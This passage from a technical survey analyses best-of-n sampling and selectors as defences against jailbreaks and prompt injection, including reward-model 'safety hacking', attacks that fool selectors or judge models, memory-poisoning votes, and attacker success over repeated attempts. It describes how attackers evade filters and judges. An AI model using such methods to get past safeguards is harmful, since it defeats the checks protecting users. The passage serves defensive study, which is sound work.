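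A simulation by Wachi and colleagues confirms that a large n does not by itself cause safety hacking. In the simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The safe responses had higher true quality, but the reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe ones. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When the researchers made the errors equally large for safe and unsafe responses, the rate fell to zero by n = 32, because the reward model could then reliably pick the better responses.

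### Safety hacking in a language model

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models. They collected 714 harmful test prompts from three standard sets, had Qwen2.5 7B write 256 responses to each, and filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 8B. They used Beaver, a reward model from the research group PKU-Alignment, to rank the responses that passed, then repeated the ranking with another reward model, Skywork. They counted a response as unsafe if a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labelled it harmful. This classifier makes mistakes, but its labels did not depend on which reward model ranked the responses.

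The rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% for a single candidate to 13.4% for 256 when Beaver ranked them, but fell to 6.8% when Skywork did. The candidates and the filter's decisions were identical, so only the ranking can explain the difference.

Wachi and colleagues divided the failures into two groups by cause. In the first, unsafe candidates passed the filter but no safe candidate did, so any ranking would have failed. In the second, both safe and unsafe candidates passed, and the reward model gave an unsafe one the top score. The table also includes a test that replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma 2B, a small filter from Google.

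| Filter and reward model | Total, n = 1 | No safe candidate passed, n = 256 | Unsafe candidate outranked safe ones, n = 256 | Total, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 14.8% |

At n = 1 every failure belongs to the first group, since there is nothing to rank. Drawing more candidates reduced that group from 9.1% to 1.6%, as supporters of best-of-n expect. If the reward model had always ranked a safe candidate first, the total failure rate would have been 1.6%. Instead, Beaver picked an unsafe response so often that the system was less safe than with a single filtered response. In almost nine-tenths of the system's failures at n = 256, a safe candidate had passed the filter but Beaver ranked an unsafe one higher.

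The increase in unsafe responses is probably larger than these totals show, because they exclude prompts on which the system abstained. With ShieldGemma, abstentions fell from 14.2% of prompts to 1.3% as n rose to 256. If abstentions count as safe, unsafe responses rose from about 10.4% of prompts to about 14.6%. Drawing more candidates reduces refusals of honest users but also gives an attacker more chances to get past the filter.

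The prompts were the same at n = 1 and n = 256, and nobody reworded them to exploit the filter or the reward model, so the rise with Beaver came entirely from the defender's own search. However, 256 candidates is far more than most developers would pay for on every reply, and an increase of about four points over that range is modest compared with what the theory allows.

### Limiting the search

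If the search itself causes harm, the defender can search less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues propose *constrained pessimistic sampling*, which adapts Huang and colleagues' idea to the candidates that pass the filter. It doesn't automatically return the one with the highest reward. It limits extreme rewards to a fixed range and then chooses at random, giving candidate i the weight

w_i = max(0, (r_i − λ)/β)

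Here r_i is the candidate's limited reward, β controls how cautious the method is, and the system sets λ so that the weights average 1. A large β makes the choice almost uniform among the passing candidates, while a small β gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring ones.

The benefit of this scheme is a limit that doesn't depend on n. If κ is the probability that a passing response is unsafe and R is the width of the range of rewards, then

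P(safety hacking) ≤ κ + √((R/β) × κ × (1 − κ))

In the simulation, κ was 0.025, R was 4 and β was 1, so the bound is 0.34 for every n. The measured rate was between 1.5% and 2.4%, whereas the rate for ordinary constrained best-of-n approached 100%. Reducing β to 0.02 raised the rate at n = 8,192 to 15%, because the method was again searching for the highest reward.

The bound can't fall below κ, since the method can't distinguish safe from unsafe responses among those that pass. Pessimistic sampling also doesn't always improve on ordinary constrained best-of-n. With Skywork and 256 candidates, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary method. Skywork usually gave its highest rewards to safe responses, so choosing partly at random discarded useful information.

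A developer would therefore gain most from knowing which of these situations applies. One check is to take responses that pass the filter, have people label them as safe or unsafe, and compare the highest rewards in each group. Average rewards are less informative because best-of-n selects the response with the highest reward. An attacker who knows the system can still look for prompts that give a different result.

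### Attacks aimed at the selector

A selector reads text that the attacker can influence. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) distinguishes the responses that are truly unsafe from those that the defence treats as unsafe. An attacker can succeed with any unsafe response that the defence doesn't treat as unsafe. A learned classifier will always miss some of these. For example, contractors working with Ziegler and colleagues wrote violent sentences that the researchers' filter passed.

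Unlike those contractors, a user of a best-of-n system has to get the generator to write the misleading text. But language models follow instructions about what a response should contain. An attacker could first look for wording that lowers a classifier's estimate of harm, and then for a prompt that makes the model include that wording in a harmful answer. If the selector is a public model such as Llama Guard, the attacker can do the first search on their own computer, without querying the system.

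Kim and colleagues showed that an attack can pass through one model to reach another, though they did not test a selector. In the defence they tested, one model paraphrases the user's prompt before a second model answers it, to destroy any optimised string of characters. The defence succeeded on almost every prompt against an ordinary attack. The researchers then wrote prompts that made the paraphrasing model leave the string intact, and the defence's success rate fell to between 10% and 38%, depending on the model that answered. In best-of-n, the response plays the same role as the paraphrase, because it carries text from a model the attacker can instruct to the selector the attacker wants to fool.

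When an attack of this kind works, extra candidates help the attacker. To beat a perfect selector half the time with n = 16, a prompt must make about 96% of responses harmful. If the selector gives its top score to any response with the misleading text, the attacker needs only one harmful candidate that contains it, and succeeds half the time when just 4% of responses meet that description. A filter on a single response would fail only 4% of the time against the same prompt.

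A judge that is a general language model is also open to prompt injection, because the candidates it reads could contain remarks addressed to it. The risk is greater if the judge reads all the candidates together, as in universal self-consistency, because text in one candidate can then affect how the judge treats the others. Scoring each candidate separately prevents this, although text in a candidate can still inflate that candidate's own score.

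These attacks are harder than an ordinary jailbreak in some respects. A single prompt has to make the model comply, make it include the misleading text, and leave the harmful content usable. The attacker also sees only the returned response, not a score, and so can't tell whether an attempt came close. A developer can make the attacks harder still by using a private selector, or two selectors with different training, since wording that misleads one may not mislead the other.

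### Votes and the consistent minority

A vote seems less exposed than a learned score because one strange candidate can't win alone, but it has a weakness in how the system decides that two responses agree. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, studied this in an assistant that answers employees' questions from a store of remembered company policies. An attacker who is a legitimate user plants one false policy, such as a wrong spending limit. The defence retrieves the relevant entries, generates five responses, each from a different random selection of five entries, and then takes a vote. As in best-of-n, the system returns one of several responses, but here they come from different inputs.

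Some of the five responses repeat the false policy and the others don't. A vote that counts identical texts favours the false answer, because the responses generated from the false entry all state the same specific figure in much the same words, while the rest express their answers or uncertainty in different ways. Two matching false answers then beat three differently worded harmless ones. Sharma calls this the *consistent minority effect*.

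The false answer wins less often when the system votes on verdicts instead of on the text of the responses. A judge model labels each response as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns a response with the most common label. In 15 trials, the false answer won the text vote 93.3% of the time and the verdict vote 13.3% of the time, on the same responses. The 13.3% figure was low by chance, as the false answer won 37.8% of verdict votes over 450 trials. Sharma did not repeat the text vote at that scale, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The new counting method clearly caused it, though, because nothing else changed.

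In most of the remaining failures, a majority of the responses really did give the wrong answer. With 11 entries in the store, each response has a 5/11 chance of being given the false one. If every response given the false entry repeats it, three or more of the five will do so 41.5% of the time, which is close to the measured rate. In a store with 20 legitimate policies, the false answer won only 8.0% of the time. When the attacker planted three false entries in the smaller store, it won 92.7% of the time.

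The verdict vote also makes poor use of the judge's labels. When three of the five responses are malicious and the judge labels them correctly, the system still returns one of them. In the 11-entry store, at least one of the five responses would come from entirely clean entries about 98% of the time, so if the labels are accurate, discarding every response labelled malicious would almost always leave a good one. Voting makes more sense when the judge can detect that two responses make the same claim but not whether the claim is true.

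The effect may be reversed in jailbreaks. Refusals often use the same stock phrases, while harmful answers to an open-ended request vary, so selecting by agreement between texts could favour the refusal. An attacker who knew this could ask for an answer in a rigid format, which would make the harmful responses similar too.

### Where unsafe output has an exact definition

Kim and colleagues give the strongest reply to these doubts about selectors. They replaced harm with an unambiguous rule that a response is unsafe if it contains the word "purple", capitalised or not. They used ChatGPT to generate 3,552 questions that tend to draw out the word, and tried to stop three small open models released in 2023 from using it. They assumed the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights.

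Training failed even with this simple rule. Models trained with the best method avoided the word on every ordinary test question, but at most 3.5% of the time when the researchers added an optimised string of characters to the question. The researchers then trained the models on examples of such strings. This protected them completely against new strings made for the earlier version of the model, but they avoided the word only 0% to 8.7% of the time when the strings were optimised for the new version. Three defences that work on the prompt did little better, succeeding between 0% and 37.5% of the time once the attack took them into account.

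A program that searches each response for the word can't fail in this way, because the prompt has no effect on whether a given response contains it. Kim and colleagues list best-of-n among the methods that work on the output, along with redrawing until a response passes. With an exact check, constrained best-of-n never returns an unsafe response, and extra candidates make the system less likely to abstain. The failures of Beaver and of Ziegler and colleagues' classifier therefore come from how they define harm, not from using selection to enforce a definition.

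Some security rules can be checked exactly. For example, an email assistant might be allowed to write only to its user's contacts. A program can check each candidate action's recipient against the list, and no wording in an incoming message will change the result. This enforces the rule about recipients completely, but it doesn't stop a harmful message to an approved address.

Most harmful text has no such definition. Describing the colour as a mixture of red and blue obeys the purple rule but conveys the same idea, and an explanation of how to make a poison can take many forms. Kim and colleagues show how easily a test can hide this problem. The DecodingTrust benchmark uses a classifier called Perspective API to decide whether text is toxic. When the researchers filtered responses with the same classifier, measured toxicity fell from between 32% and 92% to zero for all five models they examined.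 This result was guaranteed because the filter and the benchmark shared a definition, and it does not measure toxic text that the classifier misses.

A broader definition can also cause too many rejections. Kim and colleagues filtered Llama 2's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions with the HarmBench classifier, which Wachi and colleagues later used as their standard of safety. The classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

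## What repeated attempts by the attacker do

A failure rate for one query understates the risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each response is unsafe with probability p, a perfect selector fails with probability p^n, so at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p^n)^k

The table gives the results for p = 0.3.

| Candidates (n) | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
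|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 56% | 85 |
| 8 | 0.007% | 0.7% | 10,600 |
| 12 | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 1.3 million |

Under these assumptions, repetition alone favours the defender. Each extra candidate requires the defender to generate one more response per prompt, but it multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by about 1/p. If the attacker makes ten times as many attempts, two more candidates restore roughly the same protection. The advantage shrinks as p rises. At p = 0.9, the defender would need 22 more candidates to offset the same increase, and at p = 0.95, an attacker who makes two attempts on a best-of-8 system has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

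### When the selector makes mistakes

An imperfect selector removes most of this advantage. If 1% of queries return an unsafe response for any reason, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time, and adding candidates doesn't help unless it lowers that 1%. For example, suppose p is 0.3 and the selector picks an unsafe candidate 1% of the time when a safe one is available. Within 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds 84% of the time against four candidates, 64% against eight and 63% against sixteen. Beyond eight candidates, almost all the remaining risk comes from the selector.

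Repeated attempts also give the attacker more chances to get a harmful candidate that the selector wrongly chooses. If a fraction m of candidates are harmful, pass the safety filter and receive the top score, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)^(nk), which rises with the total number of candidates, nk. With m = 0.1%, 100 attempts give the attacker a 10% chance of success against a single filtered response and an 80% chance against constrained best-of-16.

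These calculations also assume that each attempt has the same chance of success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that success grows differently over repeated attempts depending on whether the prompts are near-identical, independently altered or adaptive. An attacker who repeats one wording is limited to its p, but varying the wording may turn up one with a much higher p.

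### Repetition against a single response

The best-known demonstration of repeated attempts is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, from December 2024. Hughes, Price and colleagues sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, randomly scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding typos. A grading model flagged harmful responses, which the researchers then reviewed by hand. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. When the researchers sent each request to Claude once without changes, only 0.6% succeeded.

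Many of the successes came early. With 100 variants, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9 for GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues also tried similar text changes on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, and succeeded on 93% of requests within 1,000 attempts.

Varying the text of a request increased the attacker's success more than resampling the same text. With 500 attempts, altered prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the unaltered request, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0 gave only limited protection, because each new variant still gave the model a different input. It reduced success at 10,000 attempts by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

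One measurement by Hughes and colleagues shows roughly what a second candidate would do, although they didn't test a system that selects among candidates. They resubmitted each successful prompt 100 times at temperature 1. The prompts worked again only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 24% on GPT-4o and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a perfect selector, a second candidate would have cut the success rate per attempt to between 15% and 46% of its original value, and the attacker would have needed roughly two to seven times as many attempts.

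Each further candidate would help less than the one before, because some prompts succeeded more often than others. At temperature 0, prompts that had already succeeded tended to work either almost every time or almost never when resubmitted, so extra candidates would have made little difference against those that almost always worked.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) reported another kind of unreliability, which came from randomness in the grading model. When they counted a jailbreak as successful only if the grader called it harmful ten times in a row, measured success was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to 0, so it is not evidence of how often the target model would have refused, or that a pool of ten responses would often contain a safe one.

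### Improving a prompt or repeating it

An attacker with limited computation has to divide it between finding a better prompt and sampling more responses to the prompts already found. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues ran existing attacks on four open models, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled many responses to each prompt. This let them compare different ways of dividing the same amount of computation.

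One of the attacks was GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes a compliant opening likely. Each step takes far more computation than sampling a response, but the standard version runs hundreds of steps and then samples once. Across the attacks, moving computation from optimisation to sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. Matching the standard attacks with the least computation usually took 100 to 200 samples.

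The table shows success rates for GCG after 250 steps, on 100 harmful requests.

| Target | 1 response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant opening | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response but less safe with 50. A developer who compared only single responses would pick the model that is weaker against a persistent attacker.

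Selection would change the attacker's best strategy, because raising p would help far more than making extra attempts. With eight candidates and a perfect selector, doubling p multiplies the success rate per attempt by 256. The attacker should therefore put more effort into improving the prompt than these experiments suggest.

Attackers may find it difficult to remove safe candidates from the pool, because most of the attacks Beyer and colleagues tested barely improved their prompts. They found consistent improvement only with GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. The other attacks seemed to owe much of their success to repeated sampling. GCG, however, worked mainly by making refusals rarer, which an attacker also needs to do to leave no safe candidates.

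The researchers also designed an attack for repeated sampling. It makes the first token of the response as unpredictable as possible, so that some of the sampled responses might be harmful. After 250 steps against Gemma 3 1B, the attack succeeded on 6% of requests with one response and 79% with 50. Its approach is almost the opposite of RefDiv's, which is to make the candidates alike. An attacker who keeps the worst of 50 responses benefits from rare failures, but a good selector would discard most of those failures. High success over many attempts on a single-response system is therefore weak evidence that an attack would defeat selection.

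### Predicting success over many attempts

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to predict the results from fewer attempts. Their method, SABER, fits a Beta distribution, with parameters α and β, to the results of 100 attempts at each request, and uses this approximation for large k:

success within k attempts ≈ 1 − c × k^(−α)

Here c is a constant that depends on α and β. The most accurate version replaces c with the success rate already measured at 100 attempts, S:

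success within k attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − S) × (100/k)^α

A simpler method would treat each request's observed success rate as exact. It would predict that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, even if its true rate were 1 in 500. SABER avoids this by using the other requests to estimate how many such cases there are. Across twelve combinations of attack, target and grader, its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

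Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change as k grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM beats text augmentation on the first attempt, but text augmentation, which has at least a small chance of success on most requests, is ahead by the 15th.

No study appears to have varied n and k together, but the Beta distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted allow a rough estimate for a perfect selector. The last column of the table gives this estimate, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p^8)^1000 over the fitted distribution of p.

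| Attack on GPT-4.1-mini | n = 1, k = 1 | n = 1, k = 1,000 | n = 8, k = 1 | n = 8, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27% | 75% | 10% | 30% |
| Text augmentation | 15% | 93% | 0.5% | 12% |

With 1,000 attempts, text augmentation is the better attack against a single-response system, but ADV-LLM is better against one that selects from eight candidates. The figures for n = 8 are probably too low because they ignore differences between wordings of the same request. Even so, they suggest that selection could greatly slow an attack that relies on rare successes, while doing less against one that works reliably on some requests.

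In the same model, when k is large and the selector is perfect, the share of requests that the attacker hasn't yet broken shrinks in proportion to k^(−α/n) instead of k^(−α). For text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini, α is about 0.4. To halve the unbroken share, the attacker therefore has to multiply the number of attempts by about six against a single response, and by about a million against eight candidates.

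Selector errors restore the original exponent. Suppose the selector lets through 1% of the attacks that would have succeeded against a single response. On the hardest requests, p^n is tiny, so nearly all successes come from these errors. The attacker then needs about 100 times as many attempts as against a single response, and increasing n adds almost no further protection.

### Disagreement over the scaling law

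Hughes and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate grew roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. Two later papers dispute how far this pattern holds, which affects how safely a developer can extrapolate from a small test.

Halder and colleagues propose that the unbroken share follows

C × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

where C, μ and ν are constants. The value of μ depends on the requests that are hardest to break. If some of them have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the unbroken share falls slowly, as a power of k. If the attack gives every request at least some minimum p, the share eventually falls exponentially. With a GCG string, the safest requests to Llama 3.2 3B still had a p of about 0.1. An attacker would have an even chance of breaking such a request in about seven attempts.

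Halder and colleagues didn't examine added defences, but a perfect selector would reduce that minimum from 0.1 to 0.1^n. The attacker would then need 69 attempts for an even chance of success with two candidates, and about 69 million with eight. The fall would still be exponential in theory, but too slow to matter in practice. An imperfect selector that let through 1% of harmful responses would bring the figure back down to several hundred.

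Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the fixed power law and borrows a model from the physics of glass. In this model, a harmful response has to get over a barrier. One part of the barrier, a, belongs to the request, and another, h, changes at random with each altered version of it. At temperature 1, the probability of a harmful response is

p = e^(−a − h)

Averaging over requests gives a curve that resembles a power law over a short range, but its exponent increases with k. In Biroli's tests on 400 requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A power law fitted to a small test would therefore underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, which is consistent with this.

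Biroli also questions the exponential fall. In any finite set of requests, one is the hardest. After enough attempts it is almost the only one left, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially even if the wider population follows a different law. When Biroli used smaller sets of requests, the exponential phase began earlier, as this explanation predicts.

Biroli's model has two budgets, the number of altered prompts and the number of responses to each. Both belong to the attacker, but the model still has a consequence for selection. Because h can't be negative, no random alteration can raise p above e^(−a). The fitted values put this ceiling at about 0.63 for a typical request to Llama 3.1 8B and 0.07 for a typical request to Gemma 2 9B. With eight candidates and a perfect selector, an attacker would need about 1,700 attempts for an even chance of success on Llama and billions on Gemma.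 With a single response, the success rates would be similar, at about 8% per attempt on Llama and 5% on Gemma.

Those numbers come from extending the model far beyond its data. Most of the experiments added noise to the target's internal representation of the prompt, at a strength chosen to give similar success rates across models, and the main grader flagged many harmless responses. The ceiling also applies only to random alterations. Biroli excludes attacks such as GCG that improve a prompt step by step, which are the most likely to push p towards one.

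### Published results by number of attempts

Some developers now report how attackers' success rate grows with repeated attempts, mostly for indirect prompt injection. The table gives results for Anthropic's models, as reported by VentureBeat, by The Decoder in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and by Schneier on Security in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the success rate expected after repeated attempts if each one had the same independent chance of success as the first. Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same benchmark, so the other rows don't measure progress from one model to the next.

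| Model | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts | If all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

In every row, success grew more slowly than the simple formula predicts. This suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, as in the jailbreak studies. Even so, Opus 5's rate was ten times as high within 15 attempts as on the first. In the same test, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with its competitors'.

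An average success rate per attempt is much less informative. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. If every scenario had that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 44% of the time. If the attack always worked in 3.77% of scenarios and never in the others, repeated attempts would leave the success rate at 3.77%.

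The setting also makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the graphical-interface test, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. These tests varied the number of attempts and the safeguards, but not the number of candidates.

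In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a prompt injection competition, teams that eventually succeeded first made an average of 89 unsuccessful submissions against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker, and 506 against a language model acting as a judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the counts varied enormously between teams. The results suggest that a better detector can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs several times over without the defender sampling any extra candidates.

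## Whether the compute is better spent in other ways

Drawing eight candidates generates about eight times as much text as drawing one. A developer could instead use the extra computation for longer reasoning before a single answer, for checking the prompt several times, or for answering altered copies of the prompt. The developer could also have the system search for a safe response during generation, which is how Saffron-1 beat best-of-n.

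| Use of the computation | How an attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Several candidates and a selector | Every candidate is unsafe, or the selector prefers an unsafe one |
| Longer reasoning before one answer | The model still decides to comply, or the attacker gets it to cut its reasoning short |
| Repeated checks of the prompt | The checker passes the prompt and the model complies |
| A vote over altered copies of the prompt | Enough of the copies still produce harmful answers |

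### Longer reasoning before one answer

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens, before its final answer. Developers train such models mainly to solve harder problems, but the extra steps might also help a model notice that a prompt is trying to manipulate it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The paper varied how much the models reasoned, without training them against the attacks.

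Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore any text between two markers, and the attacker wrote that text. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another task, the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained injected instructions to output a certain word. Some attacks filled the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. In others, a second language model had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure.

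On these tasks, attack success usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few arithmetic tests it rose at first, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. When the attacking model could reword a request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because many of the requests sought information that also has legitimate uses. Once the attacker removed the stated bad intent, answering might not break OpenAI's rules, but the grader still counted an answer as a successful attack. Best-of-n would have the same difficulty, because a selector also needs a definition of harm.

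Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between ranged from 15.6 to 16.8. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the figures are imprecise.

Attackers can target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable, though it worked less well on o1-preview. An operator could detect this by watching for unusually short reasoning. But at every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

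Later work on open models questions whether reasoning affects refusals much. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four models at the first token of their reasoning. With a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (chance is 50%), it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, new continuations from that point nearly always led to the same decision. Turning reasoning on changed a model's usual decision on at most 30% of prompts. It made each model either refuse more harmful requests or answer more harmless ones, but never both. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that, in the Qwen3 family, reasoning increased risk in the small and largest models but reduced it in mid-sized ones.

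### When the reasoning is visible

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, similarly found that the effect of longer reasoning depended on the kind of attack. They tested 12 open models, varying the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue. With the longest reasoning, QwQ 32B ignored injected instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%, and protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, with Qwen3 8B refusing about 70% of them at every length.

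Those figures are based only on the final answer. When Wu and colleagues looked for unsafe text in the reasoning, longer reasoning made every result worse. For prompt injection, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. For harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40%. Each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear, as with repeated attempts to attack a system.

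The danger depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is compromised if it appears anywhere the attacker can read. An attacker who injects instructions usually needs the model to act on them, so there may be no harm if the model only mentions them in its reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't protect a model that can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. Best-of-n has a similar weakness, because rejected candidates are harmless only if nobody sees them and they have no effects. If an agent can send an email while it generates a candidate, rejecting that candidate later won't undo the action, and generating eight candidates gives the attacker eight chances. The system would have to treat every candidate as a proposal and carry out only the one it selects.

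### Where extra computation helps most

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. They tested models that answer questions about images against attackers who could alter the pixels. In one test, they used the extra computation to repeat an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal. Five repetitions raised the average number of optimisation steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for a model with extensive training on altered images, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for a model with no such training.

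Another test gives weaker support. When the models reasoned before classifying 200 altered images, accuracy rose from 62% to 73% for the model with the most training of this kind and from 38% to 44.5% for the model with none. McDonald and colleagues count only the larger gain as statistically significant, but with so few images, the difference between the two gains may be due to chance. Their hypothesis could still explain an exception in OpenAI's results, where longer reasoning on the same altered images cut attack success against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%.

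Extra candidates in best-of-n sampling help most when an adversarial prompt is already unlikely to succeed on any one candidate. Training that lowers this probability therefore makes extra candidates more valuable, so a developer with a very vulnerable model should probably spend the compute on training first.

### Longer reasoning compared with more candidates

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes *parallel* computation, in which a model produces several solutions independently, from *sequential* computation, in which later steps build on earlier ones. Best-of-n is parallel and longer reasoning is sequential. Findings by Ri and colleagues suggest that if a model starts to reason towards compliance, extending that reasoning will rarely change the outcome. A new candidate starts again from the prompt and may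 be a refusal. However, best-of-n needs an outside selector, which an attacker can fool. A reasoning model doesn't need one, and its reasoning can lower p, whereas drawing more candidates cannot.

A short calculation shows when each is better. Let p(t) be the probability that a response is unsafe after t tokens of reasoning, and suppose the defender can afford T tokens in total. One long answer fails with probability p(T). With a perfect selector, n shorter ones fail with probability

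p(T/n)^n

Suppose the same compute can produce either one response with full reasoning or two with half as much, and each shorter response is unsafe 20% of the time. Both shorter responses are unsafe 4% of the time, so the longer response is better only if it is unsafe less than 4% of the time. If the selector picks the unsafe response in 10% of pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response, this threshold rises to 7.2%. The more the shorter responses' unsafe rate varies between prompts around the same 20% average, the closer the threshold gets to 20%.

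No study appears to have compared best-of-n with other uses of the same amount of compute under attack. Wu and colleagues described the security of parallel methods as largely unexplored. In OpenAI's human test, researchers reused successful prompts at other levels of reasoning, and the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Two candidates from the lowest level, with a perfect selector, would have failed between 13% and 36% of the time, depending on how much the chance of success varied between prompts. The test can't settle the question because 19% falls within that range and the results number the levels from 1 to 5 without giving the compute each one used.

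The work closest to a direct comparison is *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which concerns prompt injection. *SecInfer* draws five candidates, varying the system prompt so that the model may reason differently for each, and its selector is given the user's request. If the task has a fixed list of answers, such as sorting news stories into four topics, the system discards candidates that aren't on the list and returns the most common of the rest. For open-ended tasks, it groups similar candidates, and a judge model picks the group that best fits the request or rejects them all.

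SecInfer reduced the success of seven existing attacks to nearly zero on four models, including GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues also report that it withstood six adaptive attacks, some of which tried to mislead the judge as well as the model. Ordinary best-of-n, self-consistency and a single response with step-by-step reasoning gave only limited protection. In one example, four of the five candidates followed the attacker's instructions, but SecInfer still returned the fifth. Self-consistency takes about the same computation, so the advantage came from how SecInfer generates and selects candidates, not from their number.

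These results don't show that five candidates are better than one long chain of reasoning, because a single step-by-step response normally uses much less computation than five. The tests also suited this selector because the attacker's task was usually of a different kind from the user's. If the model was asked for a news story's topic and answered "spam", the system could discard the answer without detecting the attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SecInfer doesn't work when both tasks have the same list of possible answers. It would therefore fail against an attacker who wants a story filed under the wrong topic.

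### Checking the prompt repeatedly

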